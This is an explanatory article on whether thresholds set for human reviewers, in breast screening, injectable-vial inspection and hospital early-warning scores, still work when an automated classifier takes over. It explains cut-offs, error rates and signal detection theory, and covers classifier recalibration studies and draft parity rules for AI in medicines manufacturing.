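# Do thresholds set for human review still work when an automated safety classifier takes over?

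## What does a threshold set for human review decide?

A safety threshold is a set limit used to turn evidence into a decision. Hospitals use thresholds to decide which patients to call back, drug makers to decide which vials to destroy, nuclear engineers to decide which weld flaws need repair, and AI developers to decide whether a language model is fit for release. The people who set these limits usually expected a trained person to do the reviewing. An automated safety classifier, a program that gives each item a score or a label such as "hazardous", can now do some of that work, and its mistakes differ from a person's. How well an old limit still works after that change depends on what it was used to decide and how much it left to the reviewer.

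### A recall decision in breast screening

In the NHS breast screening programme, a specialist reader, often a radiologist, examines X-rays of a woman's breasts and decides whether she returns to routine screening or goes to an assessment clinic for more tests. *Breast screening*, the image-reading guidance for England, in its March 2024 version, requires two readers to report every case, each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, and anyone who recommends assessment to enter a reason. Services also need arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel settles a case, for instance when the two readers disagree. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* limit how many women a service may refer. The acceptable level is below 9 per cent of women at their first screen and below 4 per cent at later ones, and the "achievable" levels are 7 and 3 per cent.

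The guidance gives no size, density or score at which a shadow on the image is suspicious enough for recall. Readers rely on their own sense of that limit, which they adjust through training, audits of their own missed cancers and needless recalls, and comparison with colleagues.

Officials based the referral limit on what services were already doing. According to *Breast screening supporting information*, they set it from the interquartile range (the middle half) of services' results between April 2016 and March 2019. The same revision cut the acceptable level for later screens from 7 to 4 per cent. The limit therefore reflects how human readers behaved in those years, not a calculation of how many needless referrals one early cancer is worth.

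Readers under the same written limit also refer women at different rates. HSCNI's *BSP Annual Report 2023/24* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, gives referral rates at first screens of 3.7 to 6.3 per cent across the four screening units, all within the achievable level. Some of that spread may come from differences among the women screened rather than the readers. But *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, by Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), found nearly as much variation within a single centre, where seven readers had recall rates from 3.6 to 5.9 per cent.

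### Four kinds of threshold

The breast screening rules already contain more than one sort of threshold, and it helps to keep them apart.

A cut-off is a value on a score or scale at or above which a reviewer flags an item. Many laboratory tests need an explicit cut-off, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 3*, remark that choosing the point that separates normal from abnormal is not a trivial problem. The cut-off is implicit when inspectors check injectable medicines for visible particles. The pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, sets no size for "visible", so the cut-off is what the human eye can see. According to *FAQs concerning the visual inspection of Parenterals*, the drafters left the size out on purpose to keep the inspection of every container practicable, and inspectors as a rule notice objects from about 100 micrometres upwards.

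A performance criterion is the result a reviewer must reach in a test before anyone relies on the reviewer's judgements. *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023), from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, requires vial inspectors to take such a test at least once a year. The samples come from the manufacturer's own library of known defects, and the test must take account of the worst working conditions, such as line speed and fatigue. The English referral limit is a similar check on a whole service, applied after its reviewers have made their judgements.

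An agreement rule combines several reviewers' judgements. A service that recalls every woman flagged by either reader will recall more women and find more cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* puts the increase in cancers found at about 10 per cent. An arbitrator who sees only flagged cases can remove needless recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

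An alarm limit is the value or rate at which an alarm goes off and somebody must respond. Many hospital wards in Britain use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for six bedside measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, with extra points if the patient is on oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) calls for an urgent review by a clinician at a total of 5 or more, and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills at 7 or more.

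### Acceptance and alarm

An acceptance threshold holds each item back until a reviewer clears it. A vial, for example, stays in the factory until it passes inspection. An alarm threshold lets things continue until somebody intervenes, so a patient stays on ordinary ward care until the score reaches 5. The difference matters most when reviewing stops altogether, because the vial line then stops while the ward continues without review.

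When inspectors decide whether to accept an item, the dangerous error is passing a hazardous one. Rejecting a good vial wastes it, but if a critical defect is later found in accepted containers, PIC/S requires an investigation because the original inspection may have failed.

With an alarm, the dangerous error is failing to sound while a patient deteriorates. But false alarms use up the attention of the people who must respond, so a false alarm, unlike a wrongly rejected vial, can contribute to the next missed one. The group that designed NEWS wanted a trigger that would neither swamp the response teams with needless alerts and cause "alert fatigue", nor be so insensitive that the teams never came. In support of the limit of 5, the Royal College of Physicians point out that a score this high carries a raised risk of a serious outcome and that only about 5 per cent of patients in a typical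 acute admissions area will have such a score.

Breast screening uses one reading both to accept and to escalate. Sending a woman a letter that returns her to routine screening is an acceptance, and recalling her is an escalation.

### Counting the errors

Comparing reviewers requires counting both the hazardous items they miss and the harmless items they flag. Those counts depend on a reference standard, which is the best available determination of whether an item was truly hazardous. In the liver-scan example in *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994), the reference standard is what doctors found at necropsy, biopsy or surgery. Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 items, 100 of them hazardous by the reference standard, and flags 84 of the hazardous items and 1,571 of the harmless ones.

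| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| Passed | 16 | 8,329 | 8,345 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Six rates follow from the table:

- Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are truly hazardous: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- Sensitivity, the share of hazardous items that the reviewer flags: 84 / 100 = 84%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless items that the reviewer passes: 8,329 / 9,900 = 84.1%.
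- False alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags: 1,571 / 9,900 = 15.9%, or one minus the specificity.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are hazardous: 84 / 1,655 = 5.1%.
- Negative predictive value, the share of passed items that are harmless: 8,329 / 8,345 = 99.8%.

This reviewer correctly classifies 84 per cent of hazardous items and 84 per cent of harmless ones, yet about 19 of every 20 flags are false because hazardous items are rare. CEBM's *Diagnostic Accuracy*, a teaching guide on evidence-based medicine, distinguishes sensitivity and specificity, which describe the accuracy of the test, from predictive values, which describe how it performs in the population tested. If prevalence rose to 5 per cent and the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 22 per cent of flagged items would be hazardous. At a prevalence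 of 0.1 per cent, about one in 190 would be.

A prevalence of 1 per cent is realistic for breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a study of 1,069,566 women, reported cancers found at screening in 0.82 per cent of them and cancers found through symptoms within three years in roughly another 0.2 per cent. The table's flag rate of 16.6 per cent is unrealistically high and would put an English service far over its referral limit.

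The same reviewer could get under the limit by raising the cut-off, but would then miss more hazardous items. In a simple model of this trade-off, each item has a score for how dangerous it looks. Scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless items and mean 2 for hazardous ones. For a cut-off c, sensitivity is Φ(2 − c) and the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A cut-off of 1 reproduces the table above.

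| Cut-off | Hazardous flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93 | 3,055 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 69 | 661 | 9.5% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 225 | 18.2% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a given cut-off produces. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the better the reviewer, the closer the curve bends towards the top left corner, where every hazard is caught without a false alarm. Changing the cut-off moves the reviewer along the same curve, while reaching a higher curve requires a better reviewer or better evidence. *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* distinguishes the accuracy shown by the curve from the practical usefulness of a test, because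 the curve shows the full range of operating points and someone still has to choose one.

At a cut-off of 1.5, the reviewer flags 730 items in 10,000, well under 9 per cent, but misses 31 hazardous items, up from 16. Someone checking only the referral limit would see the improvement but not the additional misses. *Breast screening supporting information* addresses this problem in the English programme by recommending that the referral rate be read together with the predictive value and the number of cancers found. It warns that a very high predictive value may mean that a service recalls only the obvious cancers and misses small ones.

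The English screening programme plots each reader's cancer detection against their recall, which gives a rough version of an ROC plot. The chart is divided into quadrants at the national averages, and the programme does not expect every reader to reach the best one. One written rule therefore covers readers at many operating points, and officials based the limit on the combined results of those readers.

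### What the rules take for granted

Thresholds for human review also lean on abilities and weaknesses of people that no number in the rule expresses.

The reviewer knows the context. Mammogram readers should be able to see any earlier mammograms the service holds for the woman, and the screening software alerts them to symptoms she mentioned at her appointment. On the ward, a clinician's concern about a patient always overrides NEWS. A total of 4 can safely leave the decision to the nurse partly because the nurse has seen the patient.

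A reviewer in doubt can also ask for more evidence. In breast screening, a reader who is unsure whether to recall someone can ask for a technically poor image to be retaken, send the case to arbitration, or hold it until earlier mammograms arrive from another service. If readers had to answer yes or no, their errors would change even if their sense of what looks suspicious did not.

Human reviewers tire, and the rules try to allow for it. PIC/S prescribe frequent breaks from vial inspection, and *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* advises testing inspectors over their normal inspection period, for example 30 minutes. People who read breast screening mammograms typically go through a batch from 30 to 50 women without a break, at about two women a minute. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for an NHS trial,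 raises the concern that two readers who go through a batch in the same order would both lose concentration on the same women.

In breast screening, at least, the evidence does not support this worry. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity changed as 360 readers went through 200 women's mammograms without a break. Accuracy improved, and since sensitivity was flat, the gain must have come from fewer needless recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had earlier found that the recall rate was 2.3 per cent higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. A person's operating point therefore does move during a session, but not in the direction that rules about breaks are meant to prevent.

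Finally, a human reviewer looks at a limited number of items. Under NEWS, staff should check a patient who scores 0 at least every 12 hours, a patient who scores 1 to 4 every four to six hours, and a patient who scores 5 or 6 every hour. Monitoring becomes continuous at a score of 7 or more. The number of alarms on a ward therefore depends on this timetable as well as on the threshold of 5.

Small numbers of cases also limit how well anyone can measure a reviewer's accuracy. In *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis, says that the American minimum is 480 examinations a year and that, at five cancers per 1,000, some radiologists would see only two. Two cancers are too few to establish a radiologist's sensitivity, which helps explain why rules for human reviewers rely so much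 on reading volume, recall rates and test sets.

### Three answers

An organisation that replaces human reviewers with a classifier can keep the old threshold if the classifier performs at least as well as the reviewers did. For example, PIC/S requires automated vial inspection to be "equal to, or better than" manual methods. This approach is attractive because nobody has to reconsider how much risk is tolerable.

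It can instead recalibrate, which means keeping the rule and resetting the number. This makes sense if the classifier separates hazardous from harmless items well enough but produces too many misses or too many false alarms at the inherited cut-off.

Another option is to redesign the rule by changing what triggers a decision, what evidence informs it, or which part of the work people keep. The case for redesign is strongest where the old threshold depended on something the classifier cannot do. For example, a human reader might have requested last year's images in doubtful cases. If the classifier sees only this year's images, adjusting the cut-off on its score will not give it that evidence.

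## Why can the same cut-off give different results when a classifier applies it?

A cut-off is a point on a scale of scores, and a classifier has its own scale. If it scores the same items higher than a person does, the old cut-off flags more hazardous items and more harmless ones; if it scores them lower, more of both pass. Either can happen even when the classifier distinguishes hazardous items from harmless ones as well as the person does.

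### Separation and cut-off

The earlier model, with one bell curve of scores for harmless items and another for hazardous ones, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint or rare targets. The theory treats skill at telling items apart and willingness to flag them as separate quantities. The two curves overlap because some harmless items look worse than some hazardous ones. For example, some harmless shadows on a mammogram look worse than some cancers. Any cut-off within the overlap therefore leaves some items on the wrong side.

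In this theory, skill is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It is usually written d′ ("d-prime"), and a plain name for it is separation. The greater the separation, the higher the reviewer's ROC curve.

For the human reviewer in the earlier example, harmless scores averaged 0 and hazardous scores averaged 2, a separation of 2. The cut-off of 1 was one standard deviation from each average, which gave a sensitivity of 84.1 per cent and a false alarm rate of 15.9 per cent.

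Now suppose a classifier separates the items equally well but scores each one 0.5 higher. Harmless items now average 0.5 and hazardous items 2.5. The cut-off of 1 is half a standard deviation above the harmless average and one and a half below the hazardous average. Sensitivity becomes Φ(1.5), or 93.3 per cent, and the false alarm rate 1 − Φ(0.5), or 30.9 per cent.

| Reviewer | Cut-off | Hazardous flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) | All flags |
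|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| Classifier, scores 0.5 higher | 1.0 | 93 | 3,055 | 3,148 |
| Classifier, scores 0.5 higher | 1.5 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| Classifier, scores 0.5 lower | 1.0 | 69 | 661 | 730 |

At the cut-off inherited from human review, the classifier misses 7 hazardous items where the person missed 16, but it flags nearly twice as many items. Raising the cut-off by 0.5 restores the human result exactly. If a classifier's scores instead run 0.5 lower than the person's, it flags fewer items but misses 31 hazardous ones, just as the person would with a cut-off of 1.5.

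Anyone who knows a reviewer's two error rates can work back to the separation. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity).

The total is 1 + 1 = 2 for the person and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for the higher-scoring classifier. Because the totals are equal, changing the classifier's cut-off is enough to match the person's results. If the classifier's total were only 1.5, no cut-off would match them. For example, if it flagged 15.9 per cent of harmless items, as the person does, it would catch only 69 per cent of hazardous ones.

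Real scores seldom form two bell curves of equal width, so values of d′ calculated from published error rates are rough. But whatever the shape of the curves, adding a constant to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change the ranking of the items, so the ROC curve stays the same.

### What a cut-off implies about costs

Signal detection theory also gives a rule for setting the cut-off. Let q be the probability that an item with a given score is hazardous. The expected loss is q times the loss from a miss if the reviewer passes the item, and (1 − q) times the loss from a false alarm if the reviewer flags it. The reviewer should flag the item when passing it has the higher expected loss, which happens when q / (1 − q) exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

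Bayes' theorem splits the odds q / (1 − q) into two factors. One is the odds before anyone looked at the item, prevalence / (1 − prevalence). The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among hazardous items than among harmless ones. Rearranging gives the rule: flag when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

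In the worked example, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1 and about 7.4 at a score of 2. Prevalence is 1 per cent, so the first bracket equals 99. The person's cut-off of 1 is therefore right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Possibly nobody wrote that figure down, but anyone who defends the cut-off by weighing misses against false alarms must accept a ratio close to it.

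The likelihood ratio at a score of 1 is only 0.37 for the classifier that scores everything 0.5 higher, so an organisation that keeps the cut-off at 1 acts as if a miss were 269 times as bad as a false alarm. With the classifier that scores everything 0.5 lower, it acts as if a miss were only 36 times as bad. Either way, the organisation has changed how it weighs misses against false alarms without anyone deciding to.

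The rule also explains why 0.5 is not automatically the right cut-off for classifiers that give scores between 0 and 1. Even if such a score is an accurate probability, 0.5 is the right cut-off only when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. In the worked example, an item reaches a 0.5 probability of being hazardous at a score of about 3.3 on the original scale. A reviewer who flagged only items above that score would catch about 10 of the 100 hazardous items.

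The best cut-off depends on prevalence as much as on the weight given to each kind of error. Suppose prevalence falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent while a miss still counts as much as 99 false alarms. The required likelihood ratio is now about 10, which puts the cut-off near 2.2, and sensitivity drops from 84 to 44 per cent. When hazards are rare enough, the policy that minimises the weighted total of errors can miss more than half of them. A regulator may well refuse to accept that, but refusing means giving each miss more weight, and it is better to do so openly.

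### How people move their cut-off

A classifier's cut-off stays fixed unless its operator changes it, but psychologists have repeatedly found that a person's cut-off shifts with how often hazards appear.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one. According to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they missed 16 per cent when one display in ten contained a target and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

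Those extra misses may not be due to carelessness. If the volunteers' separation stayed the same, the rise in misses from 7 to 30 per cent means their cut-off rose by about 0.95 standard deviations. Under the cost rule, a reviewer with a separation of 2 should raise the cut-off by 2.3 standard deviations when prevalence falls from 50 to 1 per cent and costs stay fixed. By that comparison, the volunteers moved their cut-off in the direction the rule prescribes, but not as far.

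*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search for rare targets (1 to 30 per cent of displays) with a search for common ones (40 to 60 per cent). People's cut-offs were higher when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations of the spread between observers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Separation, which psychologists confusingly call "sensitivity", hardly changed (the difference was 0.13, and the interval included zero). The size of the shift may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies reported bigger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

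People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that prevalence changed both people's cut-off and the time they took to declare a display empty, but not how well they separated targets from non-targets. They concluded that rarity affects two settings, one for how suspicious an object must look and another for when to give up the search. An ordinary image classifier has no setting for when to give up, because it runs the same computation on every image.

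*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It tracked the attention of 60 members of the public as they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If this is right, some of what looks like a cautious cut-off is inattention. The distinction matters to anyone who wants a classifier to imitate a human reviewer, because a higher cut-off is easy to copy but there is no point in copying lapses of attention.

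Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that newly trained screeners also missed rare targets. The closest test in medicine is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case had been added. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

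The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A change of cut-off alone does not fit these numbers very well. The clinic results imply a separation of about 1.4. At that separation, a reader who moved the cut-off far enough to miss only 12 per cent of cancers would wrongly flag about 42 per cent of harmless cases, not the 27 per cent seen in the laboratory. So the radiologists may also have told the images apart better in the laboratory, perhaps because they knew they were in a study or were looking harder. With only 50 harmless cases, the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the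 two settings differed in more than prevalence, and argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Which way a person's cut-off moves depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right, presumably because they learn from a long run of "correct, nothing there" to expect nothing. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they instead began to count milder cases as the rare category became rarer. Screening readers rarely find out straight away whether they were right, so laboratory results with constant feedback may overstate how far their cut-offs move.

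The evidence that people respond to stakes is weaker. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. But Wolfe, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this tendency, and that telling yourself the task is important does not help. Similarly, AuntMinnie reported that in a study of 13 breast imaging specialists, led by Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital, radiologists who worried more about malpractice or were more averse to risk did not recall more women.

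People applying a rule therefore adjust it in a way that nobody designed, and a classifier does not. That can be an advantage, since a classifier gives a cancer the same score whether it follows ten harmless images or ten thousand. But somebody now has to notice when prevalence or costs have changed and reset the cut-off.

### A preset cut-off in Grampian

The drift in a person's cut-off can also be useful. When the images change, a person can get used to the new look, while a fixed cut-off stays the same even though the scores have changed. Researchers saw this happen in NHS Grampian, the health board for north-east Scotland.

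They tested a commercial program called Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on past mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia takes the four standard X-ray views and gives a score from 0 to 1. Kheiron had preset the cut-off at 0.1117. The screening service, which used two readers and arbitration, had recalled 5.0 per cent of the women. Kheiron staff ran the program without seeing which women had cancer, and university data scientists compared its scores with the outcomes.

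Mia would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women at the preset cut-off. On the 45,444 visits that the researchers kept for testing, the figure was 48.3 per cent. Most of the problem was the position of the cut-off, because the program ranked the images well. The area under its ROC curve was 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 95 per cent of the time.

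The researchers then gave the maker data from 16,204 visits, including outcomes, to work out a cut-off for Grampian. The first attempt, 0.2938, exposed a second problem. The classifier's monthly recall rate jumped at a particular date on each of four mammography machines, and the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The classifier had not changed, but it would have recalled between 8.3 and 13.2 per cent of women in a month with the old machine software and between 23.8 and 38.6 per cent with the new. In the terms of the worked example, that is a rise in scores of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

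The upgrade included several image enhancements, but the human readers performed much as before. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8 to 6.9 per cent before the upgrade and from 2.5 to 7.9 per cent after it. Sensitivity went from 85.4 to 87.9 per cent and specificity from 95.1 to 95.6 per cent.

The maker set a cut-off of 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it, because no single cut-off could suit both versions.

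| | Cancers flagged (of 303) | Specificity | Recall rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cut-off | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% | 48.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, two recalibrated cut-offs | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% | 5.4% | 10.7% |

The recalibrated cut-off missed 21 more cancers than the preset one but avoided about 16,000 false alarms, or about 760 for each additional cancer missed. The preset cut-off would therefore have been the better choice only for someone who considered one missed cancer worse than about 760 needless recalls.

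Even with the new cut-offs, Mia did not perform like the human reader. It flagged 16 more cancers, a difference just short of statistical significance, and raised about 215 extra false alarms for each one. Raising the cut-off further would not have closed the gap. The error rates imply a separation of about 2.5 for Mia and 2.75 for the reader, so at the reader's specificity Mia would have caught roughly 80 per cent of the cancers, compared with the reader's 86 per cent. Mia's referral rate of 13.0 per cent on its own would also exceed the English limit of 9 per cent for first screens. The researchers suggested using Mia together with human readers, for example as one of the two readers.

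The reference standard favours the humans. It counts only the 303 cancers that the screening service found, so a cancer that every human reader missed could not count against the first reader. The researchers looked separately at 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. With the recalibrated cut-offs, Mia would have recalled 47 of them, including all three whose cancers were clearly visible on the earlier images. A program that recalled 13 per cent of women at random would pick up about 18 of the 138, so most of the 47 look like real detections.

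The Grampian results bear only indirectly on thresholds set for people, because the maker chose the preset value of 0.1117 for the program, using other data. The maker had previously calibrated the program on a range of machines that included an older model from the same manufacturer. The program's cut-off failed in Grampian, where human readers had no such difficulty. The results also cover only one product, in a version from before 2023, in one service with mostly White patients. Still, if a cut-off chosen for a classifier can go wrong after a software upgrade on a separate machine, there is even less reason to assume that one chosen for people will work unchecked when a classifier applies it.

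### One program at two cut-offs

Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a newer comparison in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2025. They tested Transpara 1.7.1, a program from ScreenPoint Medical that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. According to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025), they used examinations from 2010 to 2019, radiologists' original reports, and a state cancer registry that showed which women were diagnosed within a year.

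The categories give a user two natural cut-offs. The higher one flags only elevated risk, and the lower one also flags intermediate risk. The table shows the results that AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives for 26,693 standard digital mammograms. The last column is calculated from the other figures with the bell-curve formula.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Separation (d′) |
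|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 93.3% | 7.2% | 2.7 |
| Transpara, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 86.3% | 14.0% | 1.75 |
| Transpara, intermediate or elevated | 94.0% | 58.6% | 41.8% | 1.77 |

The program's two operating points look very different but imply almost the same separation, as signal detection theory predicts when only the cut-off moves. Using the same program on the same images, a clinic could accurately report that the software missed more cancers than radiologists did or that it missed fewer, depending on which cut-off it picked.

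The radiologists had a separation of 2.7, which put them on a higher curve. At their specificity of 93.3 per cent, the program would have caught about 60 per cent of cancers. On these figures, no cut-off would have let the program match the radiologists on both error rates at once, so recalibration alone would not have been enough for this program.

Part of the gap may come from how the study counted cancers. Women recalled by a radiologist had further tests, which could find a cancer within the year. Women flagged only by the program had no further tests, and if a cancer surfaced two years later, the study counted the flag as a false alarm. Unlike the radiologists, the program also could not take earlier examinations into account, which would lower its separation. According to AuntMinnie, Chen's team suggested that this partly explained the higher recall rates.

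The choice of cut-off matters even if radiologists keep the final say. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false alarms in the elevated category and 7,365 in the intermediate one. Chen and colleagues worried that radiologists might feel obliged to recall every woman in the intermediate group, or might defer to the software against their own judgement. The intermediate category could then end up working as a cut-off.

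The share of patients in a named risk category can also change. Among the 4,824 women's examinations that Chen's team tested with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, the program rated 12.1 per cent as elevated risk. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* covers a later version of the same vendor's software, which put 3.8 per cent of 24,520 tomosynthesis examinations from 2024 and 2025 in that category. The two groups of women also differed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall came from the new version. But a clinic with a rule to recall everyone at elevated risk could have seen its workload change by a factor of about three under the same rule.

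Classifiers can also flag too little. In August 2025 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported on a competition in which researchers tested 1,537 programs on 10,830 single-breast examinations. The median program flagged 1.7 per cent of examinations, with a specificity of 98.7 per cent and a sensitivity of only 27.6 per cent.

Even a program that matches the human recall rate can recall different women, and so make different errors. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison of needless recalls in which women with dense breasts accounted for 24 per cent of those made by software alone and 57 per cent of those made by radiologists alone.

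### How far people differ from one another

Human reviewers' cut-offs vary too. Giess's team noted that recall rates in the United States range from 3.4 to 30.7 per cent, as AuntMinnie reported. Nearly all recalled women are healthy, so the recall rate is close to the false alarm rate. If all the radiologists had the same separation and saw similar women, their cut-offs would span about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in the worked example. Some of the spread in recall rates surely comes from differences in patients, legal climate and practice.

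The team's own data covered 61,198 examinations, with an overall recall rate of 9.3 per cent. Experience made the clearest difference. Radiologists with more than 20 years' experience were 57 per cent less likely to recall a woman than those with fewer than ten. Reading volume had a less consistent effect. Compared with radiologists who read fewer than 1,250 examinations a year, those who read 1,250 to 1,900 were 23 per cent less likely to recall a woman, but those who read more than 1,900 were only 8 per cent less likely.

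Equipment also affects human readers. AuntMinnie's *DBT has lower recall rate in large U.S. study* describes more than 2 million examinations by 198 radiologists, who recalled fewer patients with tomosynthesis than with standard digital mammography. They also found more cancers, so the better images seem to have helped them distinguish cancer from non-cancer. The Grampian upgrade raised the classifier's scores without that benefit, so the old cut-off produced more recalls.

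"The human cut-off" is therefore a range, and whoever replaces human reviewers with one classifier has to pick a point in it. The choice is also riskier, because the classifier applies a badly placed cut-off to every image it reads. When one radiologist in a group recalls too many or too few women, the error affects only that radiologist's share of the women, and comparison with colleagues' figures helps reveal it.

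## Is it enough for the classifier to match the human inspectors it replaces?

Human reviewers differ from one another, so an organisation that replaces them has to decide how good the classifier must be. Regulators of injectable medicines use the parity criterion, which requires a classifier to perform at least as well as the human process it replaces. This is a sensible minimum, but the usual test compares average results on a small set of known defects. A classifier can pass that test while missing one kind of defect much more often than people do, or while throwing away many good vials.

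### The case for parity

Human inspectors let some defective vials through, and regulators have long accepted that risk. If a machine misses no more defects than the inspectors did, patients should be no worse off.

The criterion also stops regulators from setting too high a standard for a machine. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a good-practice guide from the ECA Foundation, describes the search for particles as probabilistic. An inspector may reject a vial on one pass and accept it on the next. If the rules required a machine to catch every particle, manufacturers would have to keep using human inspectors who catch fewer.

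A company that wants to apply the criterion must first measure its own inspectors, which can be worthwhile in itself. In a November 2026 column for Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari writes that most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

An official can compare the classifier with human inspectors without understanding how the classifier works. The company has both inspect the same containers and shows the official the two sets of results.

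### The "No decrease" clause

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a set of draft rules on artificial intelligence, would extend the parity criterion from vial inspection to every model used in medicines manufacturing that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Section 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires a model's performance criteria to be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". It adds that the company should therefore know how well the old process performs.

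Other clauses partly determine how strict this is. Under section 3.2, companies are to divide the items a model will see into subgroups where appropriate, for example by factory, equipment, product, or type and severity of defect. The criteria may differ between subgroups, and a specialist in the process must set them before testing starts (section 4.2). Section 5.2 requires enough test items in every subgroup to measure performance with adequate statistical confidence.

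The draft leaves open whether a model has to match people in every subgroup or only overall. A strict official could apply section 4.3 to each subgroup's criterion. A company could argue that it replaced one process with one model, and compare only the two overall figures. Under the company's reading, a model would be allowed to do worse than people on a rare defect if it did better on common ones.

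The choice of measure matters too. Section 4.1 lists sensitivity, specificity and accuracy among its examples. Suppose 1 per cent of vials are defective and human inspectors wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good ones. A machine that accepts every vial is right 99 per cent of the time, so it beats the inspectors on accuracy even though it catches no defective vials.

A company sets a harder test if it compares sensitivity and specificity separately. In Grampian, the recalibrated mammogram classifier flagged more cancers than the first human reader, but also more healthy women. It would have passed a requirement to match the reader on missed cancers and failed a requirement to match the reader on needless recalls.

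None of this is in force yet. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S jointly drafted the annex, and the public could comment on it from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final text by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) put publication in early 2027. Bhandari wrote on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a consultation draft, so section 4.3 has no final wording to compare with the original.

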